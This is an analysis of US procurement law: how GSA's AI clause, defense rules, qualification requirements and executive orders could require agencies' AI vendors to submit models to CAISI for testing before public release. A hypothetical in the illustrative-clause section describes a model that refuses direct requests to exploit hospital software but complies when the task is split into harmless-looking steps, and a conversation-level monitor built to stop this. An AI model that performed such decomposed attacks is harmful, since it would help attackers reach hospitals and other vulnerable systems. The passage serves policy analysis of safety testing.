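### How close the successor term comes to pre-release testing

An agency can run its benchmarks only on a system already deployed for government users. By then, the public usually has access to an ordinary commercial model too. The term on successor models is different because it concerns a model that the agency has not started to use and that might not yet be on the market.

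The evaluation period depends on when the vendor retires the old model, not when it releases the new one. A vendor that releases a new model on January 10 and plans to retire its predecessor on July 1 can comply by giving the agency access on June 1, nearly five months after the public release.

Developers often keep old and new models available side by side in this way. In an example Zava gives, Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026, that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet on November 30 and recommended that they move to Sonnet 5.5. The 61 days between the notice and the retirement would leave an agency plenty of time for a 30-day comparison. But a model that a developer recommends to its customers in general has already been released.

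The term comes closest to pre-release testing when a vendor plans to switch all its customers to a new model on the day it launches. If the launch is on March 31, the vendor could let the agency start testing before release, on March 1, or it could keep the old model running for the agency until April 30. Either choice gives the agency 30 days with both models. The second uses some computing power but lets the vendor avoid showing anyone an unfinished model, so many vendors would probably prefer it.

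Even the vendor that chose early access would promise only reasonable efforts. The agency would test whether the new model answered overtime questions as well as the old one, but the reported terms give it no power to delay the launch if the results are bad.

The term is even weaker when the contractor did not develop the model. Many agencies buy AI from an integrator, a firm that builds a product around another company's model. If that company decides when to retire the model, the integrator must tell the agency within five business days of learning of the decision. It must then make best efforts to provide the successor "as soon as it becomes available", according to Zava's summary. An integrator often gets a new model at the same time as other business customers, so the agency would not get earlier access.

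A new model that does not replace one already in the contract triggers no evaluation period. For example, a developer that supplies an agency with a writing assistant might build a separate model for finding software vulnerabilities. Because that model would not replace anything the agency uses, the developer could release it without offering the agency any time to test it.

The seven-day notice does not help with this, because it follows a change that the contractor has already identified as harmful. GSA's June draft also required 30 days' written notice before a contractor added or replaced a model, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). An agency might learn from such a notice that a new model was coming, but the notice does not give the agency access to the model.

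### Objections, and what GSA changed

GSA received more than 75 comments on the rule over the summer. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military and other agencies, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles".

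Those principles came from the President's 2025 order on "woke AI", which OMB carried out in M-26-04. GSA's June draft required a model to be truthful and a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products and services to the government, replied that no available language model can be guaranteed to answer truthfully every time. It also argued that contracting officers had no objective way to test neutrality, and that two officers might judge the same model differently.

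This was partly an objection to the quality of the tests. An agency can check answers about overtime law against the law itself, but it has no comparable standard for judging whether an essay on immigration is neutral. A contractor that failed such a test could still lose its contract and have to pay to remove its product. The Coalition asked for a duty to make commercially reasonable efforts, and GSA moved considerably in that direction. The contractor must now use reasonable efforts to make the model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and GSA removed the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments.

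Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the change with the word "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement had been, both technically and contractually. GSA cut the list of "unbiased AI principles" from the clause, but contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods tied to those principles on request. A vendor asked for its tests would have to look outside the clause to find out what to test.

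The government also kept its right to assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objected that nobody can be sure what this phrase means. McSherry worried that officials could label content they disliked "ideological" and refuse to work with the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), another digital rights group, thought the shorter final text reduced the room for such political pressure but did not eliminate it. The new power to suspend use at any time seems to make this worry more serious, since an agency can act before a vendor fails a defined test.

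Tillipman also influenced how GSA protects information about the government's use of AI. At a listening session in July, Tillipman proposed asking whether a record exists because the government used the system, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether several harmless records might reveal this when combined. GSA adopted a similar definition, which could matter for testing because a log of an agency's benchmark questions might reveal the agency's concerns.

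GSA also softened several administrative duties. The June draft required contractors to report "any known non-adherence" to the clause within 72 hours. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained that this would cover trivial paperwork errors, and the final clause limits the duty to material violations. The Coalition also wanted contractors to have a fixed period, such as 30 or 60 days, to correct a problem before becoming liable for decommissioning costs. In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), ACT also asked for time to correct problems.

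### Which companies the clause reaches

The hardest practical objection concerned firms that sell access to a model they did not build. Such a firm can document the instructions it gave the model and sample the model's answers, but it usually cannot say how the developer trained the model or what the developer's internal tests found. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that the major developers sell on standard, non-negotiable terms and do not sign separate compliance statements for each government contract.

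GSA had tried to deal with this through flow-down. The March draft made the contractor responsible for any outside company whose AI it used. In June, GSA named several roles, including developer, operator and integrator, and required contractors to pass terms down the supply chain. These terms could reach developers that had no contract with the government, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. Instead of passing the terms down, a contractor could get a signed statement from each company that the company was following the rules.

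The industry disagreed about who should bear the duties. BSA, a software trade group, wanted GSA to limit the clause to language model developers, because it thought firms that only provide a service would probably be unable to comply. Nvidia argued that duties should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". ACT asked GSA to exempt developers that publish a model's weights but do not host it as a service.

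GSA's final text is closest to Nvidia's position. It dropped the named roles and defined a subcontractor as a firm that supplies goods or services in connection with the contract and handles government data. Contractors must pass the clause down to such firms if they design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the language model, and must make best efforts to vet these firms.

The effect on testing depends on how the integrator runs the overtime chatbot's model. If the integrator sends each question to a developer's servers and returns the answer, the developer handles government data, so the integrator has to pass the clause down to the developer, which may refuse it. If the integrator instead downloads a model with published weights and runs it on its own servers, the developer never sees a government question and may not know that the contract exists.

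This distinction makes sense for data protection, because a company cannot leak data it never receives. It is much less useful for testing models before release, because in the second case only the developer has an unreleased successor, and it has made no promises to the government.

Under GSA's clause, contractors do not have to pass down the restrictions on foreign control to "fully open" models, whose developers have published their code and training data as well as their weights and design. Models that are open only in their weights do not get this exception. These rules concern where a model comes from and who controls it, and they do not require anyone to test an open model before publication.

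The Coalition proposed that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of those whose models contractors could use. It wanted to spare its members from negotiating with much larger companies. Direct negotiations would also change the government's bargaining position, because GSA would be dealing with the companies that have unreleased models and could ask them for commitments that an integrator has no power to make.

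### GSA's agreement with CAISI

In March 2026, the same month as its first draft, GSA agreed with CAISI to evaluate models on USAi, the chatbot service where GSA already ran its own performance tests. The agreement adds an evaluator with experience testing for dangerous capabilities, which a purchasing office would struggle to develop itself.

The models on USAi are commercial products, so an evaluation on the platform would normally happen after release. Agencies could still use it to check whether a model suited their work, or whether a new version had become less reliable.

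The clause and the agreement could reinforce each other. The clause gives agencies a right to run benchmarks, and CAISI has staff who know how to design them. If CAISI wrote one good test of whether a chatbot gives away private information, dozens of agencies could run it on their own systems without each hiring an expert. But CAISI's public reports have been paused since June, so it is hard for outsiders to judge what the work with GSA has produced.

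### Defense purchases

A military office that orders through GSA's contracts can get the same testing rights as a civilian agency. When the Defense Department writes its own contracts, it uses the DFARS, its supplement to the FAR. Two established DFARS clauses matter to AI vendors but do not create a right to test a model. Clause 252.204-7012 requires contractors to protect sensitive information and report cyber incidents. Clause 252.227-7013 sets out the government's rights in technical data and gives some protection to data that a contractor developed at its own expense. A developer that paid for its own model can therefore sell the military access to it without giving up all the technical data behind it.

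The military has long tested what it buys. Under section 4171 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapons program generally cannot go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed operational testing, which means trials in realistic conditions. The Pentagon is normally the first customer for a new missile, so it can test the missile before anyone uses it widely, whereas a chatbot may have millions of users before a military office considers buying it.

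Congress addressed AI models more directly in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. Section 1533 directs the Department to set up a team to oversee assessments of AI models and to develop a standard framework for them by June 2027. This could make testing more consistent across the military, where separate offices may now be judging the same model in different ways. But the section concerns models for the Department's own use and does not require developers to submit a model before offering it to the public.

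Section 1513 of the same act calls for security standards for AI that the Department acquires, covering threats such as tampering with training data and theft of model weights. The Department must impose these standards on contractors through the DFARS or similar means. They could apply while a model is still in development, before a finished product could be tested. But a contractor could meet them by showing that its weights were well guarded, without letting the government find out what the model could do.

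The authorization act for fiscal year 2027 was still before Congress in early December 2026, so it had not added any testing duty for the Department or its contractors.

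## How a contract could require testing before public release

The testing rights in GSA's clause and the defense rules cover systems that an agency already has or is about to receive. To examine a model before the public could use it, an agency would need a different kind of contract term. It could reward early testing when it compares bids, require the vendor to submit the next version of its product, refuse to buy untested models, or require the vendor to submit every powerful model it builds. Each successive option would give the agency more testing but would be harder to keep within purchasing law.

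### Credit for early testing

Agencies can score proposals on factors other than price. For example, an agency could give up to 10 points out of 100 to a vendor that let CAISI examine its latest model before release. The agency's evaluators would award the points based on CAISI's confirmation, without testing the model themselves. A vendor without that confirmation would not get these points but could still win with a better or cheaper product.

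Defense officials already score vendors on matters beyond the immediate task. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*, in force since February 2026, requires them to include a factor for supply-chain risk when they buy certain sensitive information technology. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a "primary procurement criterion", according to McCarter's *Flag On The Field*, a law firm's guide to federal AI contracts. Like dangerous capabilities, objectivity is a property of the model itself, so a factor for testing before release would not be a great departure.

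The law requires little of an agency that wants to score bidders on testing. Under section 3306 of title 41 of the U.S. Code (2023), the agency must tell bidders which significant factors it will consider and how much weight each carries. But awarding points for past testing doesn't commit a vendor to submitting its next model. If a vendor earns points by promising to submit that model, the agency has to write the promise into the contract. Otherwise, a vendor that breaks the promise loses nothing until the next competition, which may be years away.

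### A promise about the next model

The time period in GSA's successor-model term is measured from the retirement of the old model. A stronger version would measure back from the day the developer first gives the new model to anyone outside the firm. The vendor would announce that date, CAISI would test the model, and both the vendor and the agency would get the results.

The parties would then have to agree on what happens if the test results are bad. Under a term that only grants access for testing, the agency could refuse the new model for its own staff, but the vendor could still launch it for everyone else on schedule. Under a term with a hold, the vendor would also promise to delay the public launch until it had fixed the problem. Only the hold protects people outside the agency, but vendors would resist it more or charge more for it.

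The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) already has a form of advance testing for hardware, called first article approval. A contractor making a new type of parachute, for example, delivers an early unit for the government to test before the contractor starts full production. The current overhaul of the FAR kept the clauses for this, according to Bradley's instructions to Commerce Department contracting officers in *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Class Deviation for FAR Parts 1 through 53*. But before the overhaul, the FAR advised that products normally sold commercially do not usually need first article testing.

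### Only tested models may be sold

Congress has given agencies a procedure for refusing products that have not passed a test. A "qualification requirement" obliges a bidder to complete "testing or other quality assurance demonstration" before it can win the contract. Section 3311 of title 41 of the U.S. Code covers civilian agencies, and section 3243 of title 10 covers the military.

Before enforcing such a requirement, the head of a civilian agency must justify it in writing and explain why vendors have to pass before the award rather than after it. The agency must provide the standards on request, make them no more restrictive than the purpose requires, and estimate the cost of testing. It must also give vendors a prompt chance to take the test, normally at their own expense. The agency may use another agency's staff and facilities for the testing, so the Labor Department could send vendors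 to CAISI.

A vendor whose model failed could not win that contract with it, but could fix the model and try again. Under the defense statute, the agency must promptly tell the vendor specifically why the model failed.

NIST officials told GAO that no universal tests exist for AI, so publishing the standards would be awkward for now. The defense statute partly addresses this by letting the head of the purchasing office waive most of the procedure for up to two years if specifying the standards would be unreasonable. The waiver cannot be used for a qualified products list, which is a standing list of approved goods.

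If a defense agency in a hurry decides not to enforce its testing requirement in one competition, perhaps because the chatbot it prefers has not finished testing, it must repeat the whole justification before enforcing the requirement in the next, except in an emergency.

Qualification alone would not ensure testing before release, because a developer could release a model to the public and pass the test months later. Under the defense statute, an agency cannot reject a bidder merely for being off the approved list if the bidder can show that its product will meet the standards by the award date.

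An agency could try to exclude any model released to the public before it was tested. This would permanently bar even a safe model because of its launch date, and a vendor could fairly argue that a less restrictive rule would be enough. It might be better to qualify the developer instead of the model. To sell any model to the agency, a developer would have to show that it has a working arrangement for outside testing before each release. The defense statute recognizes lists of qualified manufacturers, but nobody appears to have tried this approach with AI.

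Testing could also exclude small firms. When fewer than two manufacturers qualify, a defense agency must advertise for more and pay for tests on products from small businesses that could reasonably compete. In December 2025, Congress deleted a condition that the agency first find the extra competition likely to save enough money to cover the cost, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

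### Every frontier model the firm builds

The most demanding term would require a vendor to submit all its frontier models for testing as a condition of doing business with the government, including models it never offers to an agency. A developer that sold the Labor Department a chatbot would have to let CAISI test its separate protein-design model before selling that model to biologists. If the developer refused, it would breach the chatbot contract even if the chatbot worked perfectly.

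Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 is a precedent for contract conditions that cover a whole firm. It bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, even in offices that do no federal work. The ban is still in force, and the FAR Council, which writes the FAR, proposed revisions to the rules under it in June, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

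Congress wrote that condition itself, which matters because section 3306 permits restrictive terms only if they are necessary to meet the agency's needs "or as authorized by law". Without a statute, the Labor Department would have to explain why answering questions about overtime requires testing a protein model. It might argue that it relies on the vendor's general care, or that a dangerous model from any source threatens federal networks. The second argument is true, but it applies equally to models from firms that sell the government nothing, so it seems more like a reason for regulation than a purchasing need. A firm-wide condition also raises constitutional questions, and a President who imposed one without Congress would have to show that it is connected to economical purchasing.

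### An illustrative clause

In plain words, a successor term with a hold might read as follows.

1. The contractor will notify CAISI at least 60 days before it first makes a covered model available to anyone outside the firm. Publishing the weights counts as making the model available.
2. At least 45 days before that date, the contractor will give CAISI access to the model as it will be sold and to a version with its safeguards reduced.
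3. CAISI has 30 days to test for the capabilities listed in Attachment A and report to the contractor and the contracting officer. If it does not report in time, the contractor may release the model.
4. If a result exceeds a limit in Attachment A, the contractor will not release the model until new safeguards bring it within the limit in a second test. CAISI has 10 days for that test.
5. A covered model is one that will replace a model supplied under this contract.

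Changing the last paragraph to "any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power" would turn this into the firm-wide condition.

Suppose the developer of the Labor Department's overtime chatbot plans to launch a successor on April 1, 2027. It notifies CAISI on January 31 and provides both versions on February 15. The testers compare the two to find out how much of the model's ability an ordinary customer could access.

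On March 17 the testers report that the model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software. The version for sale refuses direct requests to do so, but it complies when a user splits the work into harmless-looking steps. This exceeds a limit in Attachment A. The developer builds a monitor that examines whole conversations instead of single requests, and delivers it on March 29. The testers spend the next 10 days trying to get around it and fail. The developer launches the model on April 8, a week late.

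Under the access-only version, the developer could have launched on April 1 without fixing the weakness. Under either version, the Labor Department would have to check separately whether the new model gets overtime law right.

The default release in paragraph 3 is an uncomfortable concession, because a short-staffed test center could let a dangerous model through by being slow. But without it, the center could delay a launch indefinitely, and few developers would sign the contract.

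### Where the clause fails

Many agencies would buy the chatbot through a cloud company or a reseller, which cannot delay the developer's launch. Section 3307 of title 41 generally stops the government from making these sellers pass the clause down to the developer. The government may require a contractor to pass a clause to suppliers of commercial products only if a law or executive order that applies to those suppliers requires it, or if it is consistent with standard commercial practice.

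The same section counts a transfer between affiliates as a subcontract. A developer that set up a subsidiary to handle federal sales could therefore argue that the government cannot require the subsidiary to bind its parent, which trains the models and decides when to release them.

Open-weight models pose a different problem, because another company can sell them to an agency without involving the developer. If the developer did sign, the clause would be especially valuable, since nobody can recall published weights. But open-weight developers often earn little from federal customers, and some of the strongest are Chinese.

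A model that is used only inside the developer never triggers the clause. The developer might use it for a year to write software and run experiments, and thieves might steal its weights, without any public release. The parties could instead set the testing deadline by counting back from first internal use, but CAISI would then have to test models that were still changing, and the agency would be claiming some control over research it has not paid for.

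Developers also update models often, so the parties would have to decide whether a small improvement to the overtime chatbot counts as a replacement that requires 60 days' notice. Requiring notice for small improvements would stop the developer from fixing faults quickly, but exempting them means a developer could reach a much more capable model in small steps without ever giving notice.

The clause also does not cover developers with no federal contract. A startup that sells only to banks could release a model with the same ability to attack hospitals, and no federal purchasing office would have anything to withhold from it.

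### The preference for commercial products

A chatbot sold to the public is a commercial product, and Congress has told agencies to buy such products on terms close to those other customers get. Even an unreleased model can count as a commercial product if it evolved from one and will be on the market in time for delivery. Section 3307 requires civilian agencies to define their needs, as far as practicable, so that commercial products can meet them. A parallel section of the U.S. Code applies to the military.

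Several rules in section 3307 make it harder for a contract to require testing before release. To the maximum extent practicable, a contract for commercial products may contain only clauses that implement a law or executive order or that are consistent with standard commercial practice. The FAR must also, as far as practicable, let contractors use their existing quality assurance systems in place of government inspection or testing before they tender the product. An AI developer could cite this rule and offer its own red-teaming results instead of access to the model. In some cases an agency may ask bidders to prove that their product has achieved "commercial market acceptance", which an unreleased model cannot have.

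It is debatable whether early testing is standard commercial practice. Developers give selected customers early access, and several of the largest have agreed to give it to CAISI as well. If all the leading firms did so for a few years, an agency could plausibly describe early access as customary. It would be much harder to describe a hold on release that way, since ordinary customers cannot postpone a launch.

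The current overhaul of the FAR makes new terms harder to add. The FAR Council rewrote part 12, which governs commercial purchases, in August 2025. OMB's procurement office then told agencies they could start cutting one-third of the requirements not mandated by statute or executive order, according to Mondaq's *FAR Council Issues Rewrites to FAR Parts 8 and 12*. Agencies have used the new part 12 through class deviations, and the Council formally proposed a version of it on September 18, 2026. The comment period ended on October 19, and the Council has not set a date for a final rule, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

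Other parts of the overhaul would also affect a testing clause. Bradley notes that an agency now generally needs the Council's approval for a class deviation from the FAR, unless it is carrying out a statute or executive instruction specific to that agency. OMB (2026) has announced a process for reviewing rules at least every four years, with public comment. According to Wiley, the process would cover clauses that neither a statute nor an executive order requires, and the Council could let them expire.

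The Council also wants to abolish the annual certifications that contractors file in the government's registration system, as Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* explains. A firm-wide testing promise would have suited that system, because each firm could have made it once a year instead of in every contract.

Military buyers have even less room to depart from the commercial purchasing rules. They may treat anything sold by a "nontraditional" defense contractor, which can include AI firms new to defense work, as commercial. Once the Defense Department has bought a product under the commercial rules, it must generally keep doing so unless a senior purchasing official decides in writing that those rules no longer suit the product.

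An executive order could ease these problems, because section 3307 allows contract clauses that implement executive orders, including clauses that contractors must pass on to their suppliers. The order itself would need a legal basis.

### Needlessly restrictive terms and bid protests

Competitors enforce many of these rules. A company that wants to bid can protest that a term is more restrictive than the agency needs, but it normally has to do so before the deadline for bids. It can file the protest with the agency, the Court of Federal Claims, or GAO, which decides such disputes in addition to its auditing work. GAO aims to decide within 100 days, and the agency usually cannot award the contract in the meantime.

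The agency would have to show that the term is reasonably necessary. To justify access to the chatbot's successor, the Labor Department could say that a sudden change of model might cause the chatbot to give thousands of employers wrong answers, and that it needs time to check. This justifies testing the new model on overtime questions. The department would need a further reason to test for hacking ability, such as the risk of giving the model access to its own network. A hold on sales to other customers would be harder to justify, since the department could protect itself by keeping the old model.

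Courts have enforced the commercial preference. In 2016 Palantir sued the Army for planning to buy custom-built intelligence software without properly considering whether a commercial product would do. Palantir won, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2018. A developer could use a similar argument against an agency whose testing terms deterred every commercial seller.

A developer that sells only through a reseller probably could not bring such a suit. In *Percipient.ai v. United States* (2025), the full appeals court limited these suits to actual or prospective bidders, which excludes a company that would only be a subcontractor. The reseller could still sue, but it might not care enough about the developer's launch schedule to do so.

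### What other transaction agreements avoid

An agency with authority to make an other transaction agreement can avoid most of these obstacles. The commercial preference, the limits on restrictive specifications and the procedure for qualification requirements do not apply to these agreements. GAO will generally consider only whether the agency was entitled to use this type of agreement, not whether its terms were too demanding.

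The Defense Department could therefore negotiate something close to the illustrative clause directly with a developer in a prototype project. It could also make testing the subject of the project. If the prototype were a new method for measuring models' hacking ability, the Department would have a reason to try it on a model that attackers did not yet have. If the Department chose the developer competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can award a larger production agreement without another competition, and could keep the testing term in that agreement.

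The Labor Department has no comparable general authority, so this approach would leave out many civilian purchases. A developer would also have little reason to give up control over the launch of its main product in exchange for a prototype agreement worth a few million dollars.

### Existing systems of testing before sale

The government already refuses to buy some technology until an outsider has checked it. Agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use modules validated under FIPS 140, a NIST standard. Cloud services that hold federal data generally need authorization under FedRAMP, which GSA runs. Defense suppliers that handle sensitive information increasingly need certification under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program (CMMC).

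| | FIPS 140 | FedRAMP | CMMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What assessors check | A cryptographic module | The security of a cloud service | The supplier's own computer systems |
| Who checks | An accredited laboratory, then NIST and its Canadian partner | Usually an accredited assessor, then federal officials | The supplier itself, an accredited assessor or the Defense Department, depending on the level |
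| Time and backlog | Often more than a year in the government's queue in 2023 and 2024 | Final review cut from over a year to about five weeks, according to GSA in July 2025 | Fewer than 100 authorized assessment firms in late 2025, for an estimated 118,000 suppliers |
| Cost to the firm | Typically tens of thousands of dollars or more | From tens of thousands to millions of dollars, as GAO found in 2024 | About $105,000 to $118,000 per three-year cycle for an outside assessment, by the Department's estimate |
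| Sales to other customers | Continue | Continue | Continue |

FIPS 140 most resembles a qualification requirement for models. Its validation backlog grew so bad that NIST introduced interim certificates, which last two years instead of the usual five. A queue this long would be useless for AI, because a developer may replace a model before it is tested. The standard has also created a perverse incentive, because a validated module may need validation again after a vendor repairs a flaw in it. An agency may then have to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a safer one without a certificate. An AI testing term that treated every update as a new model would recreate this problem.

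Under FedRAMP, the government often gets technology later than the public does. Large cloud companies run separate services for federal customers and tend to add new features there after the commercial launch. The program has become faster since GSA began replacing lengthy documents with automated checks in 2025, and that August GSA gave priority to AI services. But assessors look at how well the provider protects data, so an authorized service can host a model whose hacking ability the government has not measured.

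CMMC comes closest to a firm-wide condition because it concerns how a company runs its systems rather than what it sells. Such a condition can take years to put in place. The Defense Department announced CMMC in 2019, its contract rule took effect in November 2025, and outside certification is due to become a common requirement a year after that. The cost figures in the table exclude security improvements a firm may need before it can pass. CMMC exempts contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products. If a testing program copied that exemption, it would exclude a good deal of AI.

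The AI security standards that Congress ordered in section 1513 could become an extension of CMMC, and McCarter calls them a "CMMC for AI/ML".

None of the three programs prevents a company from selling to the public while it waits for federal approval. They influence the commercial market indirectly, when a vendor decides that maintaining one secure product is cheaper than maintaining two. This works for encryption because a bank benefits from the same validated module as an agency. A requirement to test AI models before release would have an effect only if the public launch had to wait for the test, so testing a separate federal edition would not be enough.

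AI testing has one advantage over these programs because few firms build frontier models. CAISI would need to test perhaps dozens of models a year, rather than assess tens of thousands of suppliers. With enough specialist staff and computing power, it could plausibly meet a 30-day deadline.

### Enforcement

If the overtime chatbot's developer skipped the test and launched on April 1, the Labor Department could terminate the contract for cause. It would owe nothing for services it had not accepted, and could claim damages. The department could instead terminate for convenience, which requires no breach, but it would have to pay for work already done and reasonable shutdown costs. The FAR Council's June proposals would give contractors 90 days instead of a year to file a settlement claim under the standard termination rules, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*.

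Damages for an untested launch would be hard to calculate, because the department would still have the chatbot it paid for and the harm would fall mainly on other people. The parties could agree on a fixed sum in advance, but a court may refuse to enforce one that looks like a punishment. A department that depended on the chatbot might also be reluctant to lose it over a missed test.

An agency can also suspend or debar a company, which excludes it from new contracts across the executive branch. Suspension normally lasts up to a year while officials investigate, and debarment normally lasts up to three years after a formal decision. A deliberate failure to perform a contract can be grounds for debarment. But the purpose of debarment is to protect the government from unreliable contractors, not to punish them, so a developer that apologized and hired a compliance officer might well avoid debarment.

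The False Claims Act applies when a firm knowingly deceives the government to get paid. The firm can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, and a whistleblower who brings the case can receive a share of the money recovered. The Act would suit a testing clause because employees would know if their firm had given CAISI a weaker model than the one it planned to sell. McCarter already warns vendors that breaking the "unbiased AI" terms could expose them to claims under the Act.

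The Justice Department has used the Act this way in cybersecurity. In March 2025 the defense contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that included reporting a security score of 104, close to the maximum of 110. An outside consultant later put the score at minus 142, and the company did not correct its report for almost a year.

A developer that told the Labor Department it was launching without the test would breach its contract, but it would not violate the False Claims Act, because it would have deceived nobody. Even a developer that lied could argue that the promise to test was not material to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that if the government keeps paying when it knows a requirement has been broken, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that excused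 a few missed tests to keep its chatbot running could therefore weaken a later case against a developer that faked a test.

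## The President's statutory power to set contract conditions

A President would probably use an executive order to put a testing clause into every agency's contracts, and the order would need a basis in statute. The usual basis is the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, known as the Procurement Act. Presidents have used it to make contractors hold down prices, put up posters about union rights, check workers' immigration status and pay a minimum wage. Courts agree that the Act gives the President some power over contract terms but disagree about how much.

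### What the Procurement Act authorizes

After the Second World War, federal agencies bought supplies separately and often wastefully. Congress responded by creating GSA and giving the President authority over purchasing policy. Section 121(a) of Title 40 of the U.S. Code allows the President to issue policies that the President "considers necessary to carry out this subtitle", provided they are consistent with it. "This subtitle" covers GSA's powers and most of the civilian purchasing rules, including section 3306's limit on restrictive contract terms. The subtitle's purpose, under section 101, is to provide "an economical and efficient system" for buying goods and services and for related work such as inspection and setting specifications.

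If a President ordered agencies to buy only from firms whose drivers had taken a road-safety course, a court that read the Act broadly would ask whether the order had a reasonable link to economy and efficiency. Fewer crashes might mean fewer late deliveries, so the court would probably uphold the order. A court that read the Act narrowly would ask which purchasing rule lets an agency require the course. It might allow the requirement in a fuel-delivery contract but not in a software contract.

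### The D.C. Circuit's lenient test

The leading case for the broad reading is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. To slow inflation, President Carter had set voluntary limits for the whole economy, under which wages were to rise by no more than 7% a year and each company's prices were to rise half a percentage point more slowly than they recently had. A company that wanted a federal contract worth more than $5 million had to certify that it was following the limits. If it broke them, it could lose the contract and become ineligible for new ones. Officials expected the program to cover about $50 billion of purchases. Labor unions challenged the contract requirement in court.

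The court upheld the program by six votes to three because it found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the limits and economy and efficiency. The majority thought the government would save money overall, even if it sometimes had to reject the lowest bidder. Because the government negotiated most large contracts, the majority reasoned, the limits would hold down prices directly, and lower inflation would make later purchases cheaper. The majority also considered the program legally voluntary, since no company has a right to a federal contract, but it warned that the decision was not a "blank check". Judge MacKinnon, dissenting, thought Congress had meant in 1949 to tidy up federal purchasing, not to let the President manage the national economy through it.

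Carter's condition covered a company's wages and prices generally, including what it charged private customers. *Kahn* is therefore a useful precedent for a condition covering all the models a vendor makes.

President Clinton's order of March 1995 shows a limit on this power. The order barred agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced workers during a lawful strike. Clinton reasoned that strikes last longer when employers permanently replace workers, and that these employers lose experienced staff, which could make their work for the government worse. The D.C. Circuit struck down the order in *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996) because it conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, which leaves employers free to hire permanent replacements. The court also confirmed that companies can challenge such an order by suing the official who carries it out.

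The government asked for a rehearing, citing an old section of the Procurement Act that made the powers under it "paramount" to other laws. The D.C. Circuit denied the request in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Reich*, calling this reading "quite far-fetched" because it would let a President override almost any statute in the name of purchasing. The court distinguished Carter's program, which had affected union bargaining only incidentally, from Clinton's order, which was aimed at bargaining itself. No federal statute gives AI developers a right to release untested models, so *Reich* would not defeat a testing order on the same ground. But the order could not override Congress's rules on competition.

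In 2001 President Bush ordered contractors to post notices telling employees that they did not have to join a union or pay for union activities unrelated to representing workers. He justified the order by saying that workers who know their rights are more productive. In *UAW–Labor Employment and Training Corporation v. Chao* (2003), the D.C. Circuit majority admitted that this link "may seem attenuated" and that one could seriously argue that the notices would not raise productivity. It still upheld the order under what it called *Kahn*'s "lenient standards".

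### The vaccine cases

In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to make contractors follow Covid-19 safety guidance, which a federal task force then wrote. The task force required vaccination for employees who worked on a federal contract or shared a workplace with someone who did. The Office of Management and Budget determined that the requirement would make contracting more efficient by reducing absences. Federal contractors employ about a fifth of the American workforce, and states across the country sued.

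In *State of Georgia v. President of the United States*, the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled against the mandate in August 2022. The court read section 121(a) as a power to direct how agencies use the authority they already have. Agencies can set "specific, output-related standards" for what they buy, such as the load a truck must carry. But the court found no rule that let every agency base every purchase on the health of a contractor's workforce. It noted that Congress had passed separate laws to make contractors pay a minimum wage and to stop agencies from doing business with criminal polluters.

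The court also applied the major questions doctrine, under which the executive branch needs clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. It found that a general power over purchasing was not clear enough to support a vaccination rule for millions of people.

The Eleventh Circuit relied on *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), in which the Supreme Court doubted that the Procurement Act alone could support an order against employment discrimination. The Court also found that Congress was not concerned with public disclosure of contractors' trade secrets when it passed the Act. Confidential testing by CAISI would not publish anything, so *Chrysler* does not forbid it. But a developer could cite the case to argue that the government needs a more specific statute before it can demand access to secret technology.

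In December 2022, a divided Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, kept the contractor vaccine mandate blocked for a narrower reason in *State of Louisiana v. Biden* (2022). According to Morrison Foerster's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Preliminary Injunction* (2022), the court accepted that the President's power under the Act was broad but held that the major questions doctrine limited it. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Preliminary Injunction Blocking Federal Contractor COVID-19 Vaccine Mandate* explains that the majority distinguished the mandate, which controlled employees' own medical decisions, from earlier orders on immigration checks and sick leave, which controlled what employers did.

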